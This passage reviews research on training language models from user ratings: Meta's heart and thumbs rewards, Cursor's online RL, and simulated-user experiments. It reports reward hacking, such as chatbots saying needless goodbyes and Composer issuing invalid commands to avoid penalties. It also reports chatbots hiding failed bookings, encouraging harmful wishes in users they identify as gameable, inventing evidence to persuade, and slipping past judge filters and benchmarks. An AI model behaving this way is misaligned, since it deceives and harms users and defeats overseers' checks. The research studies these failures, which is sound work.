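On real conversations the judge did worse still, choosing the answer that had apparently solved the problem only 34% of the time. That figure is much less reliable, because the automatic check of whether a problem had been solved agreed with human annotators only slightly better than chance (0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). The check also favored answers that did what the user had asked, which isn't always an improvement. For example, someone who requests a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of complaints that a model classified as relevant to everyone asking the same question.

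### Two methods that trained better models

Peng and colleagues used similar logs with more success. They discarded neutral follow-ups, corrected the labels on complaints about justified refusals, and rated the remaining answers on a four-step scale from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. They counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. A reward model trained on these labels was better than several much larger ones at picking out factually correct answers, but worse on some other tests. It improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

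One experiment used the reward model's scores to train Llama 3.1 8B. Llama wrote eight new answers to each question, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, but reached only 58.6 when the experiment instead used answers Llama had written before training began. As with BlenderBot 3, the feedback was most useful when it was used to train a reward model that then scored new answers.

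Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without a reward model or labels. Their method computes the probability of each token in an answer twice, once normally and once with the user's next message o added to the prompt. The push on token yᵢ is

log [p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that one word was enough. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.5 to 0.1, the training signal for that word is log 0.2, or about −1.6, while "YES" may keep its probability and receive no signal. A thumbs-down would have penalised the whole answer. A follow-up about something else barely changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training.

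Training this way on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.3 to 51.9, with small gains on four other measures. The same number of randomly chosen conversations raised the score less, to 50.7, and slightly lowered performance on hard maths and coding questions. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged answers cut its score from 37.9 to 18.9, because many of those answers came from older and weaker models.

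That last result suggests another reason why KTO's results were disappointing, since KTO also makes praised answers from old models more probable. The newer methods either switched to fresh answers or adjusted individual tokens, and Peng and colleagues were more careful about which messages they counted as feedback. But nobody has compared all these methods on the same model and tests, and Liu and colleagues used older models, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

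Neither method can distinguish fair complaints from unfair ones without help. Suppose a passenger answers the correct refusal with "That's ridiculous, I want my money." The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues might only soften the wording if the model would keep applying the 30-minute rule after reading this. But if the model would drop the rule, training would teach it to do so before anyone complains. The researchers acknowledge that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour this way.

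### What logs can't show about cause

In the Claude data, Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that weren't really their own. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got thumbs-up more often than average. Users may have been rewarding the harmful answers, or they may press thumbs-up more readily, whatever the assistant writes, when discussing subjects such as relationships, where the risk was concentrated. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, but a thumbs-up given to the draft wouldn't reflect that regret.

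Risky conversations also made up a growing share of rated conversations during 2025, with a sharp rise around June, soon after Anthropic released new models. The new models or a change in who was rating may have caused the increase, but the researchers don't claim to know which.

The same difficulty affects the smaller logs. Students who marked a comment Good solved their assignment faster and in fewer attempts. The comment may have helped, or students may rate comments more generously when the assignment is easy. Developers who wrote more positively to Cider Chat were slightly more likely to be using it weeks later (a correlation of 0.15), but a developer whose work doesn't suit the tool is likely to both complain about it and stop using it.

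If passengers stop using a rail company's assistant after it refuses them a refund, the log can't show whether they left because of the refusal, its wording or the late train. To tell these causes apart, the company would have to vary the answer at random among passengers with similar delays.

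## Randomised trials with live users

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so any later difference in their behaviour that is too large to be chance must come from the version. Meta has published two reports on chatbots that it trained partly on users' reactions and then A/B tested. In these tests, new versions changed what users did, but it is harder to tell whether they served users better, because Meta mostly measured the behaviour it had trained for.

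### Hearts on Meta AI

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Users can press and hold one of its messages to add a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation on a friendly note.

Meta AI also collects thumbs ratings. To choose between the signals, Han and colleagues checked how each one related to retention (whether a user was still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the assistant). They adjusted for the number of prompts and image requests the user sent on the first day.

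| Ten-point rise in the first-day rate of | Change in the odds of retention |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

These relationships are weak. If 30% of users normally come back, an 8% rise in the odds makes that 31.6%. They also don't show that better answers bring people back, since someone who enjoys chatting with assistants will probably both give more hearts and return more often. A thumbs-down predicts leaving almost as strongly as a heart predicts staying, so retention alone was a weak reason for choosing hearts. Han and colleagues also chose them because their meaning is clear and because users tend to give them to encouraging, positive messages, so the training favoured cheerfulness from the start.

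The researchers then trained a reward model on a million of the assistant's messages, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Messages with hearts made up 10% of the examples, far more than occur naturally. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, so the model estimates how likely a message is to get a heart rather than whether the user is satisfied.

It gave low scores to some proper refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so they relied on a separate safety reward to correct for the low scores.

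### How well the score predicted hearts

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an 85% chance of scoring a message with a heart above one without. This may be partly because it distinguished between kinds of conversation, as hearts are more common in companionable chats. If those chats contained half of all messages and received 90% of the hearts, a model that distinguished only the kind of chat would reach 70%, counting ties as half.

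A comparison of ten earlier versions of the assistant avoids this problem, because every version answered the same 10,000 prompts. Han and colleagues compared each version's average score with the change in hearts that Meta had measured when testing it on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high. They suggest using the score to block updates that would make users less happy, alongside separate checks of facts, helpfulness and safety.

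However, Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. In such versions, a warm phrase and a satisfied user may go together because a good answer led to both. Training on the score rewards the phrase whether or not the answer was good. A high correlation among the ten versions is therefore weaker evidence about a version trained to raise the score.

### The three-arm test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama assistant with 70 billion parameters. All three used a helpfulness reward learned from expert annotators' pairwise preferences, with a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. The weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions,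 each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations (%) | 11.4 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Messages containing "bye" (%) | 0.72 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Hearts went up in the order that the reward model predicted, but by less than its scores, which rose by 18% and 33%. In a million prompts, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts and the other two about 1,097 and 1,280, which are gains of about 9.7% and 28%. The margin of error is 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and 19% to 37% for the larger. These margins assume that every prompt is independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can give many hearts. If this made the standard error 8% larger, the smaller gain would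 no longer be statistically significant, but the larger gain would remain significant even if the standard error almost tripled.

Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the differences between scores are meaningful. The helpfulness model was trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, so a gap of 0.25 corresponds to annotators preferring the higher-scoring answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 to about 52%. On that reading, the version with the most weight on hearts was noticeably less helpful than the baseline, but still useful. These figures are a reward model's predictions of annotators' judgments.

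Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. In one published example, a user says that their day is going badly. The baseline's reply ends by asking what is on their mind. The reply with the higher heart score drops that question, says that tough times are temporary and introduces a list of support services. Hearts don't show which reply is better for someone who is unhappy.

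### Why the model learned to say goodbye

The version with the most weight on hearts began ending conversations too early. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with a goodbye.

This behaviour arose because users often give a heart when they have got what they wanted and are about to leave, which is also when an assistant says goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model learned this association but not the reason for it, so it gave farewells high scores in other conversations too. Reinforcement learning then made farewells more common. In the original conversations, the user's satisfaction led to both the farewell and the heart, but a farewell doesn't satisfy a user who is still waiting for an answer.

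Han and colleagues used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so no helpfulness score discouraged needless farewells on the prompts used for hearts. They suggest that future training should reward hearts only when the answer also scores highly for helpfulness.

The percentages for "bye" include every message containing the word, even when the goodbye was appropriate. Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3. But more than 60% of the increase in goodbyes had already happened at 0.1, and both versions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. A team that looked only for absurd transcripts would have missed the change at 0.1.

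Goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts directly. If messages with "bye" get hearts at twice the average rate, increasing their share of messages by two percentage points raises the total by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. Goodbyes could have a larger indirect effect, because the trial counted hearts per prompt. Suppose one conversation in 100 gets a heart, always at the end, and each conversation has ten prompts. The rate is then 0.1%. If the assistant ends conversations after eight prompts instead, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, even though no more conversations get a heart. Counting hearts per user would avoid this.

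Hiding the offending words from the reward model might not stop such a habit. In Meta's other report, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from answers before scoring them, so that training couldn't reward emojis. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

### When likes are both target and result

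The rise in hearts is evidence that training did more than exploit the reward model, because users pressed the heart more often in new conversations. But the evidence for treating hearts as a sign of satisfaction came from assistants that had not been trained to collect them, and such training can weaken the connection, as the goodbyes show. Retention was the obvious check, since it had been part of the reason for choosing hearts, but Han and colleagues report no retention result from the trial.

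*InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at the phone maker OPPO. When users open its assistant, a small language model writes five suggested queries, and the screen shows at most three of them. If the user clicks any of them, the whole set counts as liked, and otherwise as disliked. The researchers trained the model on these outcomes with KTO. In a randomised test, the share of displayed suggestions that users clicked rose from 0.95% to 1.61%, a relative increase of 69%.

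This doesn't show what KTO itself contributes, because the control version also used it. In separate tests, giving the model the user's city and interests produced a gain of 11.6%, two ways of weighting the examples produced gains of 5.7% and 19.6%, and retraining every day on recent data produced a gain of 20.1%. Compounded, these gains almost exactly equal the total. A click is a better sign that a suggestion has served its purpose than a heart is for an answer, but users may click an intriguing suggestion that then wastes their time. To detect this, OPPO would have to measure what happened after the click.

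An earlier trial, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), did measure whether people came back. The researchers trained a reward model on signs of engagement and used it to reject a chatbot's weaker drafts. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Returning takes more effort than pressing a button, so it is stronger evidence that people wanted the product. The two trials pushed conversation length in opposite directions, since hearts favoured endings and Irvine and colleagues aimed for longer chats, and neither signal shows how long a conversation should be to benefit the user.

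### Why Meta's character chatbots relied on annotators

Nie and colleagues describe chatbots that play characters users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's stated aim for the chatbots was engagement. Although it had millions of users to learn from, the company took its main reward from annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. Users' signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Using annotators let Meta control which conversations they saw and which pairs of answers went into training. Its test of annotator agreement had also shown that it didn't need several opinions on each pair.

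Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. The predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up largely matched the annotator-based reward on which versions were better. But the researchers judged user signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and found four faults, most of them in the thumbs data.

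People often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. Predictions of thumbs-up ratings therefore favour wordy answers over clarifying questions. A rail assistant trained on these predictions might guess how late a train was instead of asking.

Users also tend to give thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, when the chatbot is likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night. This pattern produced the goodbyes on Meta AI, and Nie and colleagues link it to the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

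The ratio of likes to dislikes varies widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings well just by recognising the use. This may do little harm when the model compares two answers to the same request, but a chatbot could get better ratings by steering an ordinary conversation towards a subject that attracts more likes.

The predicted score for the latest answer also reflected earlier turns. If a user has been cheerful for ten messages, the eleventh answer scores well almost regardless of its content.

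Meta therefore used only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up, as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. The best candidate for each prompt is added to the data for the next round of fine-tuning if its score passes a threshold. This limits the harm from a faulty score, because choosing the best of four candidates makes any particular answer at most four times as likely as before, whereas reinforcement learning can keep raising its probability. The limit no longer holds if training repeats the choice many times. Han and colleagues also picked the best of four answers, but over about 10,000 training steps, and goodbyes became much more frequent. Meta's character chatbots were better protected because the predictions only supplemented the main ranking scores and the ranking data were rebuilt from recent conversations for each new version.

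### The twelfth version

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight versions of the character chatbots on randomly chosen users, typically giving the new and old versions 10% of traffic each. It measured engagement over seven days in each test. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The last two columns of the table show how often the reward model scored the new version's answer above the old one's, on prompts from users and from internal testing.

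| Version | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) | Wins on user prompts (%) | Wins on internal prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 | +3.5 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| 9 | +1.7 | +1.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | +2.1 | +3.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 | +4.5 | +18.2 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 | +0.05 | −2.9 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 | +2.1 | +19.4 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| 14 | +8.8 | +11.2 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | +0.4 | +5.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

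Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements. Seven versions did rise on each measure taken separately, but only six rose on both, and only four rose by more than the margin of error on both.

Version 12 had the highest score on user prompts, yet breadth stayed flat and depth fell. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards unusual answers, which the reward model hadn't learned to judge reliably. Annotators' preferences were the main part of the reward, so thumbs ratings alone can't explain the failure, and a reward learned from careful annotators can evidently be over-optimised too. Nie and colleagues don't separate the contribution of users' signals, but they cite the failure, together with the four faults, as a reason to use those signals only for ranking.

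Meta responded with a rule that the reward model should prefer a new version no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. According to the report, versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but its own results give version 14 a rate of 68.1%, or 64.0% under a second reward model that compares the two answers directly. Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, and version 11 had also done well despite exceeding 65%. Version 12 differs from version 14 in having a gap of 27 points between user prompts and internal prompts, compared with 11. Nie and colleagues also treat such a gap as a warning sign, and it fits their results better than the 65% limit does, although one failure is little evidence for any rule.

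The tests compared whole versions, so they don't show what thumbs ratings added. Version 9 raised breadth by 1.7%, but it also introduced image generation, which alone raised breadth by the same amount in a test against text-only chat. One test isolated a training choice. Using prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. This agrees with the evidence from public logs that old answers make poor training data.

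### Accepted and rejected code

Code suggestions produce clearer feedback. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Programmers therefore accept or reject nearly every suggestion, and they can usually see whether it fits, whereas Meta AI users give a heart to only one message in a thousand.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

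0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

In Cursor's training, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when acceptance is less likely. Cursor releases a new version to users, records which suggestions they accept or reject, and is ready for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model, released in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

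Together, those two figures leave the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged. If programmers used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept about 25. The benefit is fewer interruptions, because they would reject 54 suggestions instead of 75. Cursor's post doesn't say whether these figures come from a randomised test.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and looks at both measures, along with several others, in A/B tests. A later model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of accepted characters that stayed in the code by 20%.

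Cursor applied a similar approach to Composer, a coding agent that carries out longer tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported an A/B test in which the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, but it is harder for a model to get its edits kept by being charming than to get a heart reaction that way.

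Composer still learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed and corrected both problems.

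Meta's thumbs data discouraged clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward encouraged them because asking was safer than making an edit that might fail. Meta's predictor scored a question that got no thumbs-up lower than an answer that got one. Both problems came from responses that received no user feedback. Developers have to decide how to score such responses, and the model can exploit whichever choice they make.

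### What seven days leave out

A one-week trial can show whether a new version attracts people, but it is too short to show whether the attraction lasts. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted one model's internal activity to vary how much it sought a relationship with the user through humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest.

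In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points. If it shrank steadily, it would still have been more than 9 points at the end of the first week, so a seven-day test would have greatly overstated the longer-term appeal of the relationship-seeking versions. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two kinds at any stage.

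A short test can also undervalue a change. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog by the company's data scientists, describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. Their use of Facebook dropped at first, so a one-week test would have led Meta to reject the change. But Meta kept the experiment going for a year, and usage slowly recovered and ended up higher than with the usual number of notifications.

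Meta's measure of depth can mislead even within the week, because it covers only users who were active. If 50 people in each group send 20 messages each, and the new chatbot also attracts ten newcomers who send five each, its average depth is 17.5 compared with 20 for the old one, although nobody sent fewer messages. A version that drove away casual users would raise average depth for the same reason. Breadth would change in both cases, which is a good reason to report the two measures together.

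Even in a longer test, engagement could stay high while users get less out of the model, if attachment keeps them coming back after the enjoyment has faded. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month even as those versions became less enjoyable. Participants followed a set schedule, so the trial did not measure how often they would have returned by choice. The researchers also found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from four weeks of use.

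## Experiments with simulated users who can be manipulated

Trials with live users can't safely test the worst effects that training on ratings might have, such as a chatbot encouraging people with addictions to relapse. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users instead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They call a user "gameable" if harmful answers can win that user's approval. Within a few rounds of training, their chatbot learned to deceive and manipulate gameable users, and it could learn to do so while behaving properly with everyone else.

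### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, small by 2026 standards, that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot answered thousands of simulated users, and another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They didn't ask the simulated users for thumbs directly, because the models were bad at leaving most answers unrated. They then trained the chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down conversations with KTO and let the updated chatbot talk to new users.

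Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations across four settings, so the chatbot was never given the same one twice. In the first experiment, every simulated user could be manipulated.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Bookings | Answers that hid a failed booking | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
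| Advice on risky acts | Conversations in which the user took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers and encourage the act |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, though it gave some bad advice on risky acts and strongly tended to agree with users about politics. KTO could only reinforce answers the chatbot happened to write, and nothing directed it toward manipulative ones, so small differences between mostly harmless answers must have been enough to start the change.

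In the booking setting, a false confirmation would fool an expert as easily as a gullible user. The chatbot calls a booking program, which returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Nothing on the user's screen shows that the booking failed.

The setting with risky acts is the least realistic. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something unwise, such as skipping their medication. If they did it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings. Some real risks do feel fine at first, but real users would have that good experience only some of the time.

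The results don't depend on one model or on the details of the KTO loss. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion weights. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained the chatbot only to imitate the best-rated conversations, though it emerged more slowly and less reliably. Rewarding longer conversations of up to ten turns made training unstable and didn't increase the harm.

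In most settings, the same Llama model played both the chatbot and the user who rated it, which could have made manipulation easier to learn. The chatbot may have learned to exploit quirks in the model that people don't share.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

Presumably not everyone who discusses an addiction with a chatbot wants it encouraged, so the researchers next mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Gameable users still rewarded approval of their harmful wishes, while the others rewarded answers that were kind but set limits. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those an assistant with a memory might keep. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

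Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the chatbot learned to give them harmful answers and to treat the rest appropriately. In one example, the researchers gave the trained chatbot two nearly identical descriptions of a restaurant owner who kept losing his temper. In the first, he was willing to explore the causes of his anger, and the chatbot praised him for facing the problem. In the second, he believed the chatbot was infallible, and it blamed his staff and family and told him to be more domineering.

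The researchers' method of selecting ratings may have given the minority of gameable users extra influence. Their published algorithm picks the top sixteenth, or 6.25%, of all conversations. If every gameable user gave a top rating, 2% of users could supply 32% of the thumbs-ups. Something similar could happen in a real log if people who depend on a chatbot click more often than others.

Further experiments, in which half of the users were gameable, varied the clues. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the safety-trained model more careful. The experiment shows that removing obviously sensitive details from a chatbot's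 memory wouldn't necessarily prevent targeting, since any trait that correlates with approving of harmful answers can serve as a clue.

The chatbot made more mistakes when it had weaker clues about which users were gameable. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to distinguish them by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

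Clues that weak probably wouldn't let the chatbot learn to target a 2% minority. At those rates, among 1,000 users, it would behave harmfully with 15 of the 20 gameable ones and 196 of the other 980. Only 7% of its harmful answers would reach someone who rewarded them, so training would discourage such answers. The 2% result therefore depends on clear clues, which the notes supplied. In the later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) say that the incentive to target people depends partly on how easy they are to identify.

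The way harm was measured could also exaggerate the contrast between the groups. GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were harmful. For milder problems such as overspending, it counted encouragement as harmful only if the user was visibly gullible. The same encouraging answer could then count as harmful for one group and harmless for the other. This can't explain the reversal in the restaurant owner's case, but it makes the exact size of the gap uncertain.

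### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues found that continuing ordinary safety training alongside training on user ratings did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety training made up as much as 75% of the training data. They took two public datasets of preferences for safer or more helpful answers, split the pairs into liked and disliked answers, and added them to every round of KTO.

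The two kinds of data hardly conflict, because the safety data contained no conversations with the memory notes that marked gameable users. The chatbot could fit both by being careful in general and harmful when those notes appeared.

### Filtering with a judge model

The second remedy, filtering the training data, helped more than the first. GPT-4o-mini reviewed the conversations and removed harmful ones, regardless of how the user had rated them. The researchers tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected answers and trained the chatbot to avoid them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

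In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the research, Carroll reports some reduction in the therapy setting but only a small one for bookings. The filter stopped the booking chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking. One user wanted a pass for an international film festival but worried about the subtitles. After training with the filter, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the booking system had returned an error.

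This is arguably worse than the lie, because someone with a false confirmation will find out at the door, but someone who has lost interest in the festival may never learn that anything went wrong. The judge missed many such answers, even though the error was visible to it and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the rest. This is probably because ratings only rank answers. Among the answers that passed the filter, gameable users still preferred the more indulgent ones, and the chatbot went further in that direction than anything in its training data. Thumbs-downs could have the same effect, because gameable users mark down sensible advice and a filter for harmful answers would leave that advice in the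 disliked set. The rail company would therefore have to check its thumbs-downs as well as its thumbs-ups against its refund rules.

GPT-4o-mini also did most of the final measuring, so it could have missed manipulation that was too subtle for the filter. The remaining harm may therefore be greater than the measured harm.

Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because a behaviour that developers remove can return in a subtler form as long as the ratings still reward it. After the talk, someone asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll hadn't worked out the idea but found it interesting, because the chatbot's written reasoning sometimes named the traits that made a user vulnerable. It might help in the therapy setting, but it couldn't help with bookings, where the hidden error makes every user gameable.

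### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measures whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests one. The second measures whether it praises a poem, argument or solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures toxic language in the model's sentence completions.

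| Training | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-style talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-style talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-style talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Advice on risky acts | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original model. The one trained with added safety data scored best, although it still encouraged harmful wishes. A developer relying on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

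Part of the reason is that the tests contain none of the notes that triggered the harmful behaviour. But narrow triggers aren't the whole explanation, because the chatbot trained on risky acts also lied about bookings, a quite different task that it had never practised, and its test scores still improved. Tests based on quiz questions and praise for poems don't measure whether a chatbot will hide an error or play down a danger.

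A judge model can detect the more obvious harm if it reads the chatbot's answers to conversations like those used in training. Only the developer has those conversations, so an outside tester would have to guess which kinds of users to imitate.

The researchers had the chatbot write private notes before answering. It occasionally described exploiting the user's dependence, but far more often it wrote that the harmful advice was in the user's interest, even when this meant misreading the facts it had been given. A monitor that searched the notes for openly bad intentions would have missed most cases.

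### Are the simulated users realistic?

The obvious objection is that the researchers built the result into the experiment. They created simulated users who reward harmful responses, labelled them in the notes, and trained the chatbot on their approval. The booking program always failed, and taking a risk always led to a good experience.

Williams and colleagues accept that these details are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show what can happen in plausible conversations, not how often it happens. The 2% experiment is central to their defence because it means that only a few real people need to resemble the simulated users. Some people want approval for a bad decision, many rate an answer before its consequences appear, and nobody can mark an answer down for an error they don't know about.

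This reply is convincing about bookings, since it requires nothing unusual of the user. For the therapy setting, it shows that a small minority of manipulable users could be enough, but only if the model can recognise them and they click the rating buttons. Every simulated conversation received a score, whereas most real conversations receive none. User approval was also the main reward, and in some runs the only one. Meta and OpenAI combine user signals with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which could restrain the behaviour or merely hide it, as the safety data did in these experiments.

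Williams and colleagues didn't test real people, because repeatedly deploying such a chatbot would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite evidence from real people in a study by Wen and colleagues, where paid raters approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Faults later found in that study's code weaken this evidence. Williams and colleagues also argue that users are easier to manipulate than paid raters, because a chatbot usually has no information about the individual rater but may have a good deal about the user.

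They offer one piece of circumstantial evidence from outside the laboratory. The best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback, one of which belonged to the company behind the engagement trial by Irvine and colleagues. However, those platforms offered companionship, which may attract vulnerable people and lead to dangerous conversations regardless of how the models are trained.

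### Persuading a simulated juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models, the 4- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen3, to act as prosecutors in cases from London's historical Old Bailey trials. A larger model played a juror and stated how strongly it believed in convicting after each of three exchanges. The reward was almost entirely the change in that belief, so the experiment tests training for influence rather than for thumbs-ups.

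The setting has a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts are much easier to identify than in a conversation about someone's life. With a sceptical juror, the smaller model's average effect on the juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the larger model's from 0.37 to 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also made more invented claims when playing a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for.

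Training against a listener who was harder to convince led to more dishonesty. The smaller model used false information in nearly all cases after training against a sceptical juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief. But the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could reinforce either.

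Some of the models' inventions were not deliberate, which complicates the usual picture of a chatbot that knows the truth and hides it. When the researchers asked whether particular invented claims were true, the models sometimes accepted them, and the models became worse at recognising the same false claims as training went on. Training models to detect inventions didn't reliably make them persuade more honestly.

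The remedies worked better here than in the experiments with KTO. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, a reward penalty for unacceptable ones, and a small amount of fine-tuning on honest examples. The fixed list of evidence probably helped, because a judge can compare each claim with it.

### Siding with the grader

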